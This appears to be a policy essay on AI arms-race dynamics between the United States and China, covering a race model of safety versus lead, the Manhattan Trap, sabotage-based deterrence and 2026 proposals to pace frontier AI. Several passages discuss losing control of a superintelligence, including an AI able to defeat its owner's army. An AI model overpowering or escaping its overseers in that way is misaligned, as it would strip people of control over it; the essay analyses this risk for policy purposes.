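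A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the loser. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It can then expect almost s − Δ, since it values its own success at 1. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

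s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So a leader who wants to stay ahead can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (1), the leader's safety is 0.2/1 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.4, safety rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The teams' skills are the same in both cases, but a less hostile second team would rather accept the leader's success than risk building a more dangerous system of its own.

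More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If enmity is full, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone knows everyone's capability, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger. If the two teams knew nobody's capability, including their own, the figure would be 50%. Teams that know they are nearly level have a reason to keep cutting precautions to get ahead, whereas teams without this information don't know how close the race is. Successful spying could therefore make both sides more reckless.

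Hostile armies are among the most bitter rivals. When a software company loses to a competitor, it loses sales, but its engineers can find other jobs and its customers get a good product. Some heads of AI companies detest one another, but the courts still protect the loser's property. A general staff that loses to an enemy's AI may expect the enemy to dictate terms to its country, with no court to appeal to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

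### What the model leaves out

Nobody can measure a real project's capability or safety on these scales, so the 80% is not a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that everyone knows how safe each project is, and that the teams settle on their final choices at once instead of reacting to one another over months. It also excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

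The model has other omissions that matter more for states. Its teams can neither attack each other nor agree to stop, and it assumes that the first AI decides the whole outcome. If an army that adopted the technology six months later could do nearly as well, losing the race would be less frightening and there would be less reason to cut corners.

The formula is still useful for thinking about American policy. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a long lead over China and spend part of it on safety, and a larger lead (Δ) does allow more safety (s). But measures that lengthen the lead can also make the rival more hostile. If chip controls double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety improves from 0.5 to 0.67. If enmity instead rises to 1, safety falls to 0.4, and the controls make a disaster more likely.

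Leads in AI also tend to be short. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He criticises the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it is foolish to give up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months. That is good advice for a government that can choose calmly, but governments may ignore it because, in the race model, nearly level rivals have the strongest reason to cut precautions.

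### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of a national project to beat China to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to have it will gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts this for the sake of argument, and also assumes that governments understand the stakes and act rationally to survive. It argues that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

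The first danger is war. If China believed that an American system would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the system was finished. The United States could avoid this in three ways, but each has a flaw:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
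- The project might stay secret. But it would need so much electricity, equipment and specialist staff that China would probably notice.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

Chinese spies could end the American lead by copying the system, but security good enough to stop them would make an attack more tempting to China.

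The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman reason that a decisive advantage would probably have to come from a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden leap leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and an AI that could defeat every foreign army could presumably also defeat its owner's. The third danger is that the few people in charge of such a system could use it to overthrow their own democratic government, even if the race was meant to protect democracy from China.

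One paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. In the paper's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on the payoffs. Suppose holding back is worth 10 if the other state also holds back and 0 if it races, while racing is worth 2 if the other state holds back and 1 if both race. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected value of holding back is 10p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If winning alone is instead worth 8 and being left behind is worth −20, the state would hold back only if it was more than 91% sure that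 the other would too. Both cases are trust dilemmas, but in the second a few doubtful intelligence reports could start a race.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how trust could fail. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. If inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, the same government would wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

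Inspections are therefore essential, but they are also the weakest part of the case. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. As of late 2026, the most capable systems seem likely to come from companies that also sell them to banks and schools, so inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden project from an ordinary product launch. States can secretly break a ban that nobody can check, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

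Their argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Many officials may expect something smaller, such as better hackers and faster planning. That could be enough to make them hurry but not enough to make China bomb a data centre.

### Three risks and a doubtful race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, or people may lose control of AI. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. That risk is easy to forget in Washington, where President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

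One account of how this rivalry could lead to war depends less on a deliberate attack to stop the other side's project than on each side misjudging the other's strength. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have only rough tests of what an AI can do. Two governments could therefore each believe they were stronger and refuse to back down. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. A country that was falling behind might also hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

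Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a country would go to war to stop a rival's project. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing would be an extraordinary step. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

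They share Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubt that China is racing, and take the licensed sales of H200 chips as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing either. If they are right, the most avoidable danger is that American talk of a race persuades China to start one. Fear of a German bomb similarly drove the American atomic bomb project, but this time the frightened side could check its belief before acting on it.

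One proposal is that countries share methods for making AI safe, even with rivals, because no state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the code locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a code lock doesn't make a bomb more destructive, whereas a method that makes an AI reliably obey its commanders would also make it a better weapon. An army might therefore be more willing to share ways to detect disobedience in an AI than ways to train it to obey.

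### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint will work and rely on threats instead. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centre. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

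They think the leading powers are already in this position, because data centres are large, delicate and hard to defend. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to let rivals see some of what happens inside.

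In about 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly made, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant without starting a war. But Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. An AI developer that kept backup copies could recover from a spoiled training run faster than that. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Bombing might stop it, but unlike Iran, both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

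To sabotage a project, rivals also have to find it, and a state that expected sabotage could hide the work in ordinary commercial data centres. Some of the most important advances might be better methods, which satellites could not photograph and researchers could develop with fewer chips.

A threat can also go wrong because someone misreads it. Nuclear retaliation follows an explosion that nobody could mistake for anything else, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a state watches 50 large foreign training runs a year and has a 2% chance of mistaking each harmless one for a bid for domination. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

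1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or nearly two in three. The other side can make mistakes as well. Large training runs often fail because of faulty chips or bad code, and a nervous government might take an accident for an attack and retaliate.

More openness would reduce these errors, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it. In the race model, however, teams that can see how close they are take fewer precautions. Inspectors could avoid this conflict by reporting whether a project has crossed an agreed line but not how well it is doing, though it would be hard to confirm that a project has crossed the line without learning something about its progress.

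Deterrence by sabotage would do little against the most likely kind of military general AI, one that an army adapts from a company's finished model. Adapting a model takes few chips and little time, so there is no huge training run to sabotage. The threat might even bring armed forces closer to the laboratories, because a company whose data centre was a target for Chinese missiles would want military protection, and the government could ask for substantial control in return.

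### The proposals of 2026 to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, democratic governments and industry would together control the speed of progress, and the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its chip controls.

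On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out what an American law might contain. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier company. The government could block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release. He also wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company that made a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build better ones. He still opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

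Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed one large training run by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and the postponed training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest the plan is modest.

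The size of the delay matters because China's models trail the American ones by months. A two-month delay would use up only part of that lead. Lifland thinks, however, that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if China refused to negotiate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back by other means. He supports three bills on chips for this purpose. Whether those bills would make the race safer depends on how much they would lengthen the American lead and how much they would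 increase hostility between the two countries.

In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*), meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic, although Lifland supports several of them and wants them to go further.

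Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has done so a little. But in the race model, a leader who takes more precautions than Δ/e loses to a less careful rival, so a long delay by one company would mostly change who came first. That is a fair reason to ask for a law that binds every company. It is also reasonable to suspect a company's motives for asking, because a rich company can afford evaluators and compulsory tests more easily than a newcomer can. Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

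### Whether pacing would bind an army

Amodei's proposals are about companies. If a law based on them made companies wait before building better models, any military project that depends on a company for its next model would have to wait too. Every known American military project depends on a company in this way.

But the speed limit restricts only the use of a new model to make more capable models. It would not stop an army from using the model to plan an air campaign or fine-tuning it to choose targets. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models, the Pentagon could be using a model in war while its maker was still waiting for permission to use it in research.

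The government's power to block a model is similarly limited, because officials might readily stop a company from releasing a system that helped people make biological weapons and then want the system for themselves. The agency that judged the risk would belong to the same government as the armed forces, and in a crisis the president could press it to make an exception. Evaluators inside the companies would help only if they had clearance for the classified versions and could report problems to someone outside the Pentagon.

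A government could also be tempted to start its own project if companies slowed down, particularly if it suspected from intelligence reports that China was not doing the same. It would be quicker and cheaper for the president to exempt one company's classified work from the law. The company could then keep improving its models for the armed forces while obeying the speed limit for its other customers. Congress could prevent this by applying the same waits and outside tests to any model that the government commissions or runs.

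An American law would still not bind the People's Liberation Army. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help each side tell an accident from an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either army may build.
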